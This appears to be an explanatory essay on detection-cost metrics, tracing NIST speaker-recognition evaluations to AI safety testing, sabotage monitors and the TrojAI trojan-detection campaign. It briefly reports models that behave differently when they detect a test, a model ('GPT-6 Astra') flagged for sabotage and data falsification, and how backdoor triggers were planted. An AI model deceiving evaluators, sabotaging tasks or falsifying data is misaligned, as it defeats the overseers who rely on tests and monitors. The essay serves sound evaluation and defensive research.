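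Access to a model's internals is the most direct way to address its awareness of being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* reports that adjusting the activations of a model trained to behave differently in tests made it act as it would in real use. An organizer can do this with any downloadable model. With closed models, it conflicts with the developer's control of the weights, and Apollo Research suggests protected, isolated environments as a solution.

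A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot could in principle keep both sides' secrets. But both parties had to approve all the code before it ran, and researchers looking for unexpected signs inside a model need to try many programs. It would be more practical to agree in advance on one measurement, running the same hidden test normally and again with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and to release both scores. The organizer would also need a control run with an unrelated adjustment of the same size, because Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments could make a model return nothing.

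## How a cost metric exposes bad thresholds

Even a system that tells voices apart well will make poor decisions if its developers choose a bad threshold for answering "true". Software that monitors AI agents for misconduct also needs a threshold.

Many common accuracy measures score a system as if its developer had found the best threshold, which nobody can do reliably without the answers. These measures therefore overstate how well the system will work in use. NIST's detection cost guards against this overstatement because it depends on the decisions teams submitted.

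### The detection cost

NIST calculates the detection cost with this formula:

C = Cmiss × Ptarget × Pmiss + Cfa × (1 − Ptarget) × Pfa

Pmiss is the miss rate and Pfa is the false alarm rate. Cmiss and Cfa are the assumed costs of a single miss and a single false alarm, and Ptarget is the assumed share of recordings in which the target is speaking. NIST picks these three values to represent a possible use of the system. Przybocki and colleagues note that Ptarget need not match the share of target trials in the test. An organizer can therefore include enough target trials to measure the miss rate well and still weight the results for a use in which targets are rare.

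Before 2010, NIST treated a miss as ten times as costly as a false alarm and assumed that the target was speaking in 1% of recordings. Cmiss was therefore 10, Cfa was 1 and Ptarget was 0.01. Out of 1,000 recordings, ten would contain the target and 990 would not. A system that always answered "false" would miss all ten, at a cost of 100 units, or 0.1 per recording. A system that always answered "true" would accept 990 impostors, at a cost of 0.99 per recording. NIST divides the detection cost by the lower of these two figures, which gives:

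Normalised cost = Pmiss + 9.9 × Pfa

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that ignores the recordings and always answers "false" scores 1. A single miss carries a larger penalty than a single false alarm, but the false alarm rate counts for almost ten times as much as the miss rate because there are 99 times as many opportunities for a false alarm.

Suppose a team sets its threshold before the test, and its system then misses 10% of the targets and accepts 3% of the impostors. NIST uses the answer key to work out that a higher threshold would have given the lowest cost.

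| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the team before the test | 10% | 3% | 0.10 + 0.297 = 0.397 |
| Best possible in hindsight | 15% | 1% | 0.15 + 0.099 = 0.249 |

The actual cost is 0.397 and the minimum cost is 0.249. The gap of 0.148, called the calibration loss, is more than a third of the actual cost. The team's software tells the voices apart well enough to avoid this loss, but the team set the threshold in the wrong place.

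Only the actual cost describes what a user would have experienced, because a user has no answer key. The minimum cost still helps with diagnosis. If the gap between the actual and minimum costs is large, the team should work on its threshold. If both costs are high and close together, the team needs a better way of recognising voices.

The minimum cost cannot exceed 1, because an evaluator can always choose a threshold so extreme that the system gives the same answer every time. The actual cost can exceed 1, as *a-DCF* (2024) points out in adapting the metric to tests that include fake voices. When it does, a user would do better to ignore the system.

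### What the equal error rate leaves out

The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, so it doesn't depend on the threshold a team chose. Two teams that entered identical software with different thresholds would have the same equal error rate, however bad one of the thresholds was. Przybocki, Martin and Le, in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, write that the measure "inherently assumes an optimal calibration". They add that NIST was more interested in thresholds at which false alarms are much rarer than misses.

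In 1996, NIST introduced the decision error tradeoff (DET) curve, which shows a system's error rates across thresholds. Each point gives the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) and the miss rate (vertical axis) at one threshold. In the example above, the team's threshold and the best threshold are two points on the same curve. The closer a curve is to the bottom left corner, the better the system tells voices apart. The axes are stretched at low error rates, so the curves are often nearly straight and easier to compare.

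The DET curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of microphone added five points to every score, the curve would stay the same, but a threshold chosen before the change would now let in far too many impostors. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011), the guide to a free software package for calibrating and evaluating such systems, therefore calls this kind of curve an optimistic view of a system's decisions. NIST deals with this by marking the actual and minimum costs on the curve. The distance between the two marks shows how well the team set its threshold.

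A system can have a very low equal error rate and still be badly calibrated. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) shows that, for a well-calibrated system, the equal error rate is roughly an upper limit on the share of decisions that are wrong. It then tests one system on three collections of speech. On the collection of very clean recordings, the equal error rate was about 0.1%, so a buyer might have expected at most one error in a thousand decisions. The real error rate was far higher, and for some mixtures of targets and impostors, always giving the more likely answer without listening would have produced fewer errors.

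The clean speech differed from the data used to calibrate the system, which is called condition mismatch. The new conditions made the voices easier to tell apart but the decisions worse. Equal error rates alone would have made this look like a success. A second system, with a scoring stage trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three collections.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by choosing a threshold that only 1% of impostors exceeded in their own data. But the false alarm rate is 1% only on that data, and could easily be 0.2% or 5% on someone else's recordings. These developers are also choosing a trade-off between misses and false alarms without asking how much each kind of error harms the user.

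### Likelihood ratios and Cllr

A single threshold can't suit everyone. A bank may mainly want to keep impostors out, while the police may prefer to listen to some irrelevant calls rather than miss a kidnapper's. A developer can serve both by reporting the strength of the evidence and leaving the decision to them.

The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the recording if the target is speaking by its probability if someone else is. A ratio of 50 means that the recording is 50 times as probable if the target is speaking. This alone does not make it likely that the target is speaking, because that also depends on how likely it was before anyone listened.

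To keep expected costs as low as possible, the user should answer "true" when the likelihood ratio is at least:

Cfa × (1 − Ptarget) ÷ (Cmiss × Ptarget)

With NIST's early values this comes to 9.9, the same as the weight on false alarms. Suppose the ratio is 50. The odds that the target was speaking were 1 to 99 before listening and are now 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. Answering "false" has an expected cost of 3.4 (a 34% chance of a miss that costs 10), and answering "true" has an expected cost of about 0.66. The user should answer "true", even though the speaker is probably someone else.

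Another user might consider the two errors equally serious and expect the target in only one recording in 1,000. This user's threshold is 999. At a ratio of 50, the probability that the target is speaking is only about 5%, so the user should answer "false". Both users can make the right decision from the same output if the ratio is calibrated. For a stated ratio of 50, this means that the share of target trials given that ratio should be 50 times the share of impostor trials given it. An evaluator can check this with the answer key.

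Most systems start with a raw score that has no such meaning. Teams usually convert it to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by multiplying it by one number and adding another. They choose the two numbers using earlier recordings with known answers.

In 2006 NIST invited teams to submit likelihood ratios as their scores, and began to evaluate them with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez explained the reasons for this measure in a paper that year. It is calculated as follows:

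Cllr = ½ × (the average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over target trials + the average of log₂(1 + LR) over impostor trials)

LR is the likelihood ratio the system gives for each trial. A perfect system would give infinitely high ratios to targets and zero to impostors, so its Cllr would be 0. An uninformative system would always give a ratio of 1, so its Cllr would be 1, because log₂(2) is 1.

Confident mistakes raise the Cllr sharply. A ratio of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the target average if the target is speaking. If an impostor is speaking, the same ratio adds about 10 to the impostor average, ten times as much as a ratio of 1, which favors neither possibility. A system that often overstates the evidence can therefore score worse than 1.

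Brümmer and de Villiers show that Cllr is equivalent to adding up a system's error rates over every possible threshold, so a team can't get a good score by setting just one threshold well.

### The 2010 change

In 2010, NIST made false alarms much more expensive in its core test. It set the costs of a miss and a false alarm to 1 each and assumed that the target would be speaking in only one recording in 1,000. Always answering "false" now cost 0.001 per recording, and dividing by this gave a new formula:

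Normalised cost = Pmiss + 999 × Pfa

The weight on false alarms had risen about a hundredfold, from 9.9 to 999. NIST kept the old values as the main measure for all but one of the optional tests, and also calculated the old cost for the core test to compare results with earlier years.

The new values suit someone searching many calls for one person. In a search of a million calls, a false alarm rate of 1% would leave an analyst with about 10,000 irrelevant calls to check. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) describes low false alarm rates as the region of interest for intelligence applications.

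Under the new formula, the best threshold in the earlier example has a cost of 0.15 + 9.99 = 10.14, about ten times the cost of always answering "false", which is 1. The threshold the team actually chose has a cost of about 30. The system may still be useful with a much higher threshold. If it missed 40% of targets but accepted only 0.02% of impostors, the cost would be 0.60. However, any false alarm rate above about 0.1% makes the cost higher than 1, even if the system never misses a target.

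According to Brümmer and de Villiers, participants did not know at first how to calibrate their systems for these values. NIST had also underestimated how many trials it needed to measure such rare errors. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) describes an extended test that NIST added after teams asked for more trials.

Agnitio in South Africa, Brno University of Technology (BUT) in the Czech Republic and CRIM in Canada submitted a joint entry. Their slides for NIST's June 2010 workshop, *ABC and CRIM*, give their results on the extended test. The costs below use the new formula.

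| Recordings compared | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interviews, matching microphones | 1.0% | 0.22 | 9.29 |
| Two interviews, different microphones | 1.8% | 0.34 | 1.16 |
| Interview and phone call | 1.7% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Interview and phone call recorded by a room microphone | 1.9% | 0.36 | 1.93 |
| Two phone calls from different numbers | 1.9% | 0.32 | 1.73 |

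The team's system had both its lowest equal error rate and its highest actual cost on the interviews with matching microphones. In four of the five conditions, always answering "false" would have scored better than the system did, although the minimum costs show that the system could have been very useful with the right threshold.

The cost of 9.29 also shows how much a threshold's quality depends on the assumed use. The false alarm rate behind it was at most 0.93%, since 999 × 0.0093 is about 9.3. Under the old formula, the same false alarms would have added less than 0.1 to the cost. So the threshold was bad for finding one voice among thousands, but might have been good for the use NIST had assumed two years earlier.

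After the evaluation, the team worked out what had gone wrong with the phone calls. Its entry combined several smaller systems, one of which was broken. Removing that system cut the actual cost from 1.73 to 0.81. The team then repaired it, put it back and corrected mistakes in its development data, which brought the cost down to 0.51. Replacing a complicated method of combining the systems with a simple one reduced it to 0.36. The minimum cost barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.30, so a team that looked only at that figure would have had little reason to search for these faults.

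Part of the trouble came from NIST's 2008 answer key, where the team found duplicate identity numbers that made some correct answers look like false alarms. A few wrong labels matter much more when false alarms have a weight of 999.

The team never explained its failures on the room microphone recordings. In three of the four conditions that involved microphones, only one of its component systems had an actual cost below 1. That system did not use score normalisation, which corrects for equipment that raises or lowers scores. The team wondered whether this was why the system had succeeded. The team still concluded that the new metric was "difficult, but do-able" and the exercise worthwhile.

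CRIM's separate entry in the optional tests had milder problems. In seven tests under the old values, its actual cost was always within 0.06 of the minimum. In the one test under the new values, the actual cost was 0.41 and the minimum 0.25. The tests also differed in the amount of speech, so the new values may not account for the whole difference.

Doddington analysed the calibration of a few systems that had performed well in 2010. He pointed out that NIST's results depend on the accuracy of a system's decisions as well as on its ability to tell voices apart. He proposed a modified cost function that would better reflect calibration at low false alarm rates.

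Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011) write in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* that many systems reduced their false alarm rates, and suggest that the new measure may have helped to focus research on this. This is plausible, but they worked for the organizer that chose the measure, and a team can also reduce false alarms by raising its threshold and accepting more misses. The new measure's clearer benefit was exposing calibration failures that the equal error rate would not have shown.

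### Tuning to the official threshold

When an organizer announces a single set of costs in advance, teams can tune their systems to the threshold those costs imply and neglect all others. For example, a system might overstate its evidence by squaring every likelihood ratio, so that a true ratio of 100 comes out as 10,000. If its developers know that the official threshold is 9.9, they can divide every ratio by 9.9. A true ratio of 9.9 then comes out as 9.9, and the system makes the best possible decisions at the official threshold. But a user who needs a threshold of 999 will get "true" answers when the real ratio is only about 99, a tenth of what the user requires.

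Brümmer and de Villiers make the same criticism in general terms. A team can make any score look calibrated at one known threshold by shifting it up or down. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) explains that, until 2010, NIST's main measure judged calibration at only one threshold in each test.

In 2012 NIST stopped asking for true-or-false decisions. It required likelihood ratios instead and applied the thresholds itself. It averaged the costs at two thresholds, 99 and 999, which correspond to equal error costs and targets in 1% and 0.1% of recordings. In 2021 it again averaged two costs but assumed targets in 1% and 5% of recordings, so the weights on false alarms were 99 and 19.

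Sadjadi and colleagues compare actual and minimum costs for every team in the 2021 round. In the audio test, most of the leading systems were well calibrated, even though the recordings could differ in language and source. This was a clear improvement on 2010, when one of the strongest teams did worse than a constant answer in most of the conditions above. But the comparison somewhat favors the newer systems, because the 2021 weights on false alarms were much lower.

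The 2021 round also tested systems that combined a person's voice and face. Using both substantially reduced the cost, but the actual costs remained well above the minimum. Sadjadi and colleagues traced this mainly to the face recognition part. For example, suppose the voice gives a ratio of 5 and the correct ratio for the face is 10. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 50, below the threshold of 99. If the face recognition software outputs 1,000 instead, the combined ratio becomes 5,000 and the system wrongly answers "true".

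Teams also had much less material for calibrating the face recognition software, which may have contributed to the problem. NIST's development data contained 388 target trials for faces and more than 14,000 for voices.

Averaging two thresholds makes tuning harder but doesn't prevent it, because a team can scale and shift its scores to fit both. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) compares several ways of choosing the scale and shift. It uses about 120 million scores from earlier rounds and tests the results on about 80 million trials from 2012. Methods that gave more weight to high thresholds had lower official costs than the standard method, but at least one of them was less well calibrated at low thresholds. With only two numbers to adjust, the researchers could not make the system accurate at every threshold.

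This kind of tuning is legitimate if the official thresholds match what users need. Teams should concentrate on the errors that matter most, and NIST chose its values partly to make them do so. The harm comes when someone with different needs treats a good official score as proof that the system is well calibrated in general.

Cllr addresses the criticism more completely because it covers every threshold, but it gives little weight to the highest ones, which apply when targets are very rare. In those cases, even a useless system makes few errors by always answering "false", so they add little to the total. In the 2012 experiment, the standard method, which closely resembles minimising Cllr, did better at low thresholds and worse at the high ones that NIST used. So a good Cllr is weak evidence that a system can search a million calls without producing more false alarms than an analyst can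 handle.

Brümmer and de Villiers suggest plotting a system's actual cost across a wide range of assumed conditions, relative to the cost of the better constant answer under each. Users can then find the point that matches their own situation and see whether the system would help them. In an artificial example, Brümmer and de Villiers distorted a perfectly calibrated system's output in several ways. Most of the distorted versions were worse than a constant answer somewhere on the plot. The exception understated the evidence by halving the logarithm of every ratio, which turns 10,000 into 100. This version was less useful than the original system but never worse than a constant answer.

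Likelihood ratios also give the organizer a simple defence against tuning, though NIST publishes its thresholds and so does not use it. The organizer applies the threshold after the deadline, so it could announce only a range beforehand, such as 10 to 1,000, and draw the exact values once all the results are in. Teams would then have to calibrate their systems across the whole range.

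## Applying cost metrics to rare and serious failures

In speaker recognition, the detector is the software that answers "true" or "false". In a safety test, it may be a classifier that screens users' requests for misuse, a grader that checks transcripts for misconduct, or a model that assigns a confidence level to an answer. It may also be a developer who judges whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold and needs stronger safeguards. To calculate a detection cost, an evaluator must count misses and false alarms, which requires knowing the right answer to each trial.

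| Detector | Miss | False alarm | Can an evaluator count both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Lets a harmful request through | Blocks a harmless request | Yes, on requests that people have labelled |
| Transcript grader | Overlooks misconduct | Flags innocent behaviour | Yes, if people planted the misconduct or checked every transcript |
| Model stating its confidence | Doubts an answer that is right | Is confident in an answer that is wrong | Yes, on questions with known answers |
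| Developer judging a danger threshold | Clears a dangerous model | Restricts a safe model | Hardly ever |

Counting errors gets harder once a classifier is in use. The developer can find false alarms by reviewing blocked requests, but finding misses would mean searching through everything the classifier let pass.

To test graders, an evaluator needs material where the truth is known. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life because he could spot every false statement himself. He then tested whether language models could also spot them, and the best graders reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of false statements that a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A grader that missed 13% of the false statements but raised no false alarms would score 0.93, as would one that caught them all but was wrong in 13% of its flags. These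 two graders would suit very different jobs, so a safety evaluator should report the two error rates separately.

A developer judges each new model only once and often never learns whether its judgment was right. If it restricts a model, nobody finds out whether an unrestricted release would have done harm. An accident may be the only way anyone learns that a cleared model was dangerous.

### NIST's public-safety image test

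NIST has already applied the detection cost to general AI models, in a test for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which evaluates models submitted by developers. NIST (2026) describes the task as a basic step towards helping emergency dispatchers, who can't watch large numbers of cameras at once. The model receives a fixed prompt and three still frames from a video, and must answer yes or no to whether the frames show evidence of a public safety event. The test set contains 9,000 images, three for each of 3,000 trials. The videos were scripted, and people watched them to supply the right answers.

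NIST set the cost of a miss to 1 and the cost of a false alarm to 20, and assumed that an event is taking place in 1% of cases. Always answering "no" therefore costs 0.01 per trial. Dividing by this gives:

Normalised cost = Pmiss + 1,980 × Pfa

The weight of 1,980 is the cost ratio of 20 multiplied by 99, the number of non-events for each event. It is twice the weight that caused so much trouble in the 2010 speaker evaluation. The choice is surprising for this task because NIST warns in its introduction that a slow response to an emergency can lead to deaths, whereas the false alarm it describes requires a dispatcher to spend time looking at some pictures. NIST does not explain the ratio.

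With a weight this large, 3,000 trials are very few. Even if none of them contained an event, one false alarm would be a rate of 1 in 3,000 and would add 0.66 to the score. If half contained an event, one false alarm would add 1.32, and the model would do worse than one that always answered "no".

As of August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one score for this test, 0.0688 (95% confidence interval 0.0309 to 0.104), without stating whether it was normalised. NIST does not interpret the score, but readers can use NIST's formula to work out what it would mean in either case.

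If the score is normalised, the model raised no false alarms, because a single one would have added at least 0.66. The whole score then comes from misses, and the model missed 6.9% of the events, which would be an excellent result.

If the score is the raw cost, it is about seven times the 0.01 that a model would get by always answering "no". Misses can contribute at most 0.01 to a raw cost, so nearly all of it must come from false alarms, at a rate of 0.30% to 0.35%, or at most about ten in the whole test. Under NIST's assumptions, a dispatcher would do better to switch the model off, even though a person looking at its answers might think it very accurate.

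The score is probably normalised, since NIST calls the normalised cost the "final metric" in its specification. The entry may be only an illustration, because it is named "Example Model 1" and its submission date of 1 May is four weeks before version 1.0 of the specification. NIST plans to update its leaderboard periodically, and could remove the doubt by labelling the score and showing the two error rates beside it.

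### What a test without errors can show

If the score is normalised, its confidence interval is misleading. NIST calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It draws 3,000 trials at random from the 3,000 in the test, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times and reports the range that covers most of the results.

Resampling works well for misses, because some resamples contain more of them than others. But if the model raised no false alarms in the real test, no resample can contain one. Every resample then gives a false alarm rate of exactly zero, as if NIST had proved that the model never raises one.

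Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in N independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/N. If the true rate is p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small and falls to 5% when pN is about 3. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20.

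In the AITE test, a model that raised no false alarms in 3,000 trials could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 0.1%. The score multiplies this rate by 1,980, so false alarms could add up to 1.98. A model with a published upper limit of 0.104 could therefore have a true cost of about 2, twice that of always answering "no". To show that false alarms alone would not push the cost above 1, NIST would need nearly 6,000 trials without an event and with no false alarms.

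Safety claims need many more trials, because a model may receive millions of requests.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 7% | about 70,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A company whose model solved none of 40 hacking puzzles can therefore rule out only a success rate above about 7%, and only on puzzles of the same kind. By the same rule, a developer's record of danger judgements could prove little. Even 50 judgements without a mistake would leave an error rate of up to 6% possible, and nobody could confirm that there had been no mistake.

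When failures do occur, the rule of 30 gives the number needed for a reasonably precise rate. A tester who observes at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. The rule is usually credited to Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, an overview of the speaker campaigns. The number of rare errors varies from test to test by roughly its own square root, which is about 5.5 for 30 errors. A 90% interval extends about 1.6 times that far in each direction, or nine errors out of 30.

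At an error rate of 1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials to collect 30 errors, and at 0.1% about 30,000. Some recent safety tests are near this threshold. When OpenAI simulated about 54,000 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra, just enough to meet the 30-error rule. In Apollo Research's test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, which leaves a margin of about 40% either way. In both cases the margin accounts only for chance, so if OpenAI's monitor missed half of the serious cases, the true rate was double the measured one.

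Biometric testers routinely use both methods. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), which sets the tests for certifying fingerprint and face login, covers bootstrapping and the rule of 3 for false accepts and false rejects. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), the British edition of the international standard for biometric testing, includes the rules of 3 and 30, which assume that the comparisons are independent.

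Trials in safety tests are often not independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the evaluator has 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and finding no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* deals with a similar problem by averaging error rates over people instead of over attempts, so that heavy users don't dominate the result. A safety evaluator could likewise average over scenarios and resample whole scenarios when calculating the confidence interval.

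Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for requests that cause a failure, while the rule of three applies only to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test. Three thousand trials of ordinary harmful requests without a failure therefore can't put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success.

Even a very large test may measure the wrong thing. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, define uncertainty as doubt about how well a result represents what it is supposed to measure. They point out that testers usually measure a proxy for what they want to know. In the AITE test, scripted scenes stand in for real emergencies, and NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. A test of weapons knowledge is an even weaker proxy, because knowing the answers is only part of building a weapon. More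 trials would narrow the confidence interval but would not improve the proxy.

### Scoring a model's confidence

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a mistake and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model with even a small chance of being right can raise its expected score by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to bluff. When they asked a model for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

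One proposal is to tell the model how sure it has to be before answering. Each question comes with a confidence target, t, and an explanation of the scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence target. This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise.

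NIST's detection cost works on the same principle, and the AITE test contains a hidden confidence target. Since a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss, a model should answer "yes" only if it puts the probability of an event above 20/21, or about 95%. NIST's specification does not give the wording of the prompt. Unless the prompt states the costs and the 1% event rate, a model lacks the information to set this threshold, and the test partly measures whether its default level of caution happens to match NIST's assumptions. Speaker recognition teams, by contrast, always knew the costs in advance.

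*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question, first under ordinary scoring and then with a stated penalty of 1 point for each mistake.

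| Model | Ordinary scoring | Ordinary scoring, with check | Stated penalty | Stated penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced the number of false answers but lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. Under the stated penalty, the check raised every model's score.

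Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at these penalties, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models were overconfident, like the speaker recognition systems in 2010 that did worse than giving the same answer every time once false alarms were penalized heavily. This is a warning for safety work, where a penalty of 9 is low.

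An evaluator could instead ask the model how confident it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" for a probability below 10% to "Almost certain" for one above 90%. Such labels are too coarse for serious failures, because "Almost certain" covers both a model that is wrong once in 15 answers and one that is wrong once in 10,000. Models' estimates may also be poor. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models usually stated less confidence in their false answers than in their correct ones, but that their confidence often remained high when they were wrong. For one version of DeepSeek, average confidence was nearly the same for false and correct answers. With a confidence target, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on these statements, because it scores what the model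 does at each penalty.

Some current benchmarks count mistakes separately. In the 2026 index from Artificial Analysis, accuracy on a test of 3,000 factual questions makes up 10% of the total score, and a low rate of false answers makes up another 5%. This rewards caution, but less than accuracy. The index also includes a test of office tasks that gives no credit for a task in which the model violates a guardrail. This penalty is weak, because a model that can't finish the task within the rules may score no worse by breaking them. A negative score for violations would correct this.

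Stating penalties in the prompt makes a test less like ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely tell a model how confident it should be. A model may abstain when a prompt explains the scoring but still guess confidently when a user doesn't mention it. The scoring instructions also make it obvious that the model is taking a test. An organizer should therefore run some of the questions without these instructions and compare the results.

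### Disputed costs and probabilities

Informed people may disagree by a factor of a thousand or more about the cost of missing a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, and about how common such attempts are. No past cases exist to settle the disagreement. A critic could reasonably object that putting these guesses into a cost formula only makes them look scientific.

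But an organizer can't avoid the guesses by leaving out the formula. A developer that tunes its misuse classifier to block 1% of harmless requests has decided how many harmful requests it will let through to keep customers happy, even if nobody wrote the decision down. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* argues that fixing the false alarm rate in this way may be easier, but is not safer or better.

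Because NIST published the costs it assumed for the AITE test, anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary look at some pictures can challenge that assumption by swapping the two numbers. With a cost of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the weight on false alarms falls from 1,980 to 4.95. Ten false alarms in 3,000 trials without an event would then add less than 0.02 to the score instead of 6.6. The choice of costs determines whether such a model is rated nearly perfect or worse than useless, which an unexplained accuracy figure would have hidden.

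People can also vary the assumptions and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a company must choose between two monitors that look for sabotage by its AI agents. The strict monitor misses 20% of sabotage and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions. The sensitive monitor misses 5% but wrongly flags 1%. Each false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time. The sensitive monitor is better if a missed case of sabotage costs more than the amount below.

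| Assumed frequency of sabotage | Cost of a miss above which the sensitive monitor is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | $6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | $600,000 |

Two managers might disagree a hundredfold about how common sabotage is, and about whether a missed case costs $10 million or $10 billion, and both should still choose the sensitive monitor. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates favor different choices, and the table shows where the better choice changes.

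This also suggests that an organizer should fix the official costs before the test, so that no developer can choose costs that favor its own system. The organizer should also publish the number of misses and false alarms in each condition, so that others can apply their own costs. Wayman and colleagues recommend that testers state how they expect people to use a result. They also cite international guidance that distinguishes between uncertainty estimated from repeated measurements and uncertainty estimated by other means, such as expert opinion. An assumed frequency of sabotage would usually rest on expert opinion, and the organizer should report whose opinion it used.

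The critic's objection is stronger when costs are extreme. If someone regards a catastrophe as infinitely bad, blocking every request is the best choice under the formula, whatever the test results. If the cost is very high but finite, the result depends almost entirely on a tiny miss rate, which is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one case of sabotage in 1,000, an organizer would need to test it on about 3,000 realistic cases without a miss. The organizer would have to invent nearly all of them, and the monitor might be better at catching invented sabotage than real sabotage.

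Varying the assumptions helps even less with a developer's judgement that a model is safe to release. The company can compare the two monitors because it has measured how often each one is wrong. Nobody has measured how often developers wrongly clear dangerous models, so even if people agree on the cost to assign to a catastrophe, they have no error rate to multiply it by.

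## Campaigns to detect hidden behaviour in models

To measure how often auditors miss a hidden flaw in an AI model, an organizer needs models whose flaws it already knows. The simplest way to get such models is to plant the flaws deliberately. The largest campaign of this kind was TrojAI, which began in 2020. IARPA funded it, and NIST scored the entries.

Participants wrote software to judge whether a model contained a trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign model whose training pictures include a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes a normal accuracy test, but it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for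 a speed limit sign.

An alignment evaluation has the same difficulty when a model behaves well in every test but badly in a situation nobody tried. TrojAI is therefore the closest precedent for an organizer-run alignment campaign, although most of its models were small and did a single task. AI laboratories and Britain's AISI have since run smaller exercises on language models.

### One round of TrojAI

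*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators, from NIST and partner laboratories, made the models. In the early rounds, they created training pictures by pasting a traffic sign onto a street scene. To plant a trojan, they added a coloured polygon to some signs of one kind and changed the labels. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign but left those labels correct, so that the trigger worked only on the chosen kind. Some triggers had to be in a certain place or colour, and others were a colour filter over the whole picture.

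A badly trained model also misclassifies signs, so a detector could score well by detecting poor training instead of trojans. The evaluators therefore required high accuracy from every model, with or without a trojan. They also trained the models to resist the small distortions that can fool most image software. Over the programme they made 19,264 models, about half with trojans.

For the fourth round, in February 2021, participants received 1,007 models for practice. NIST kept 288 test models and 288 holdout models to itself. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes and ran each detector on a machine without internet access. The detector had to output the probability that each model contained a trojan.

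NIST kept the detectors, so it could reuse them. When the third round opened, Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, announced that NIST had already run the earlier detectors on the new test models. In the speaker evaluations, NIST had to ask teams to rerun their earlier systems themselves.

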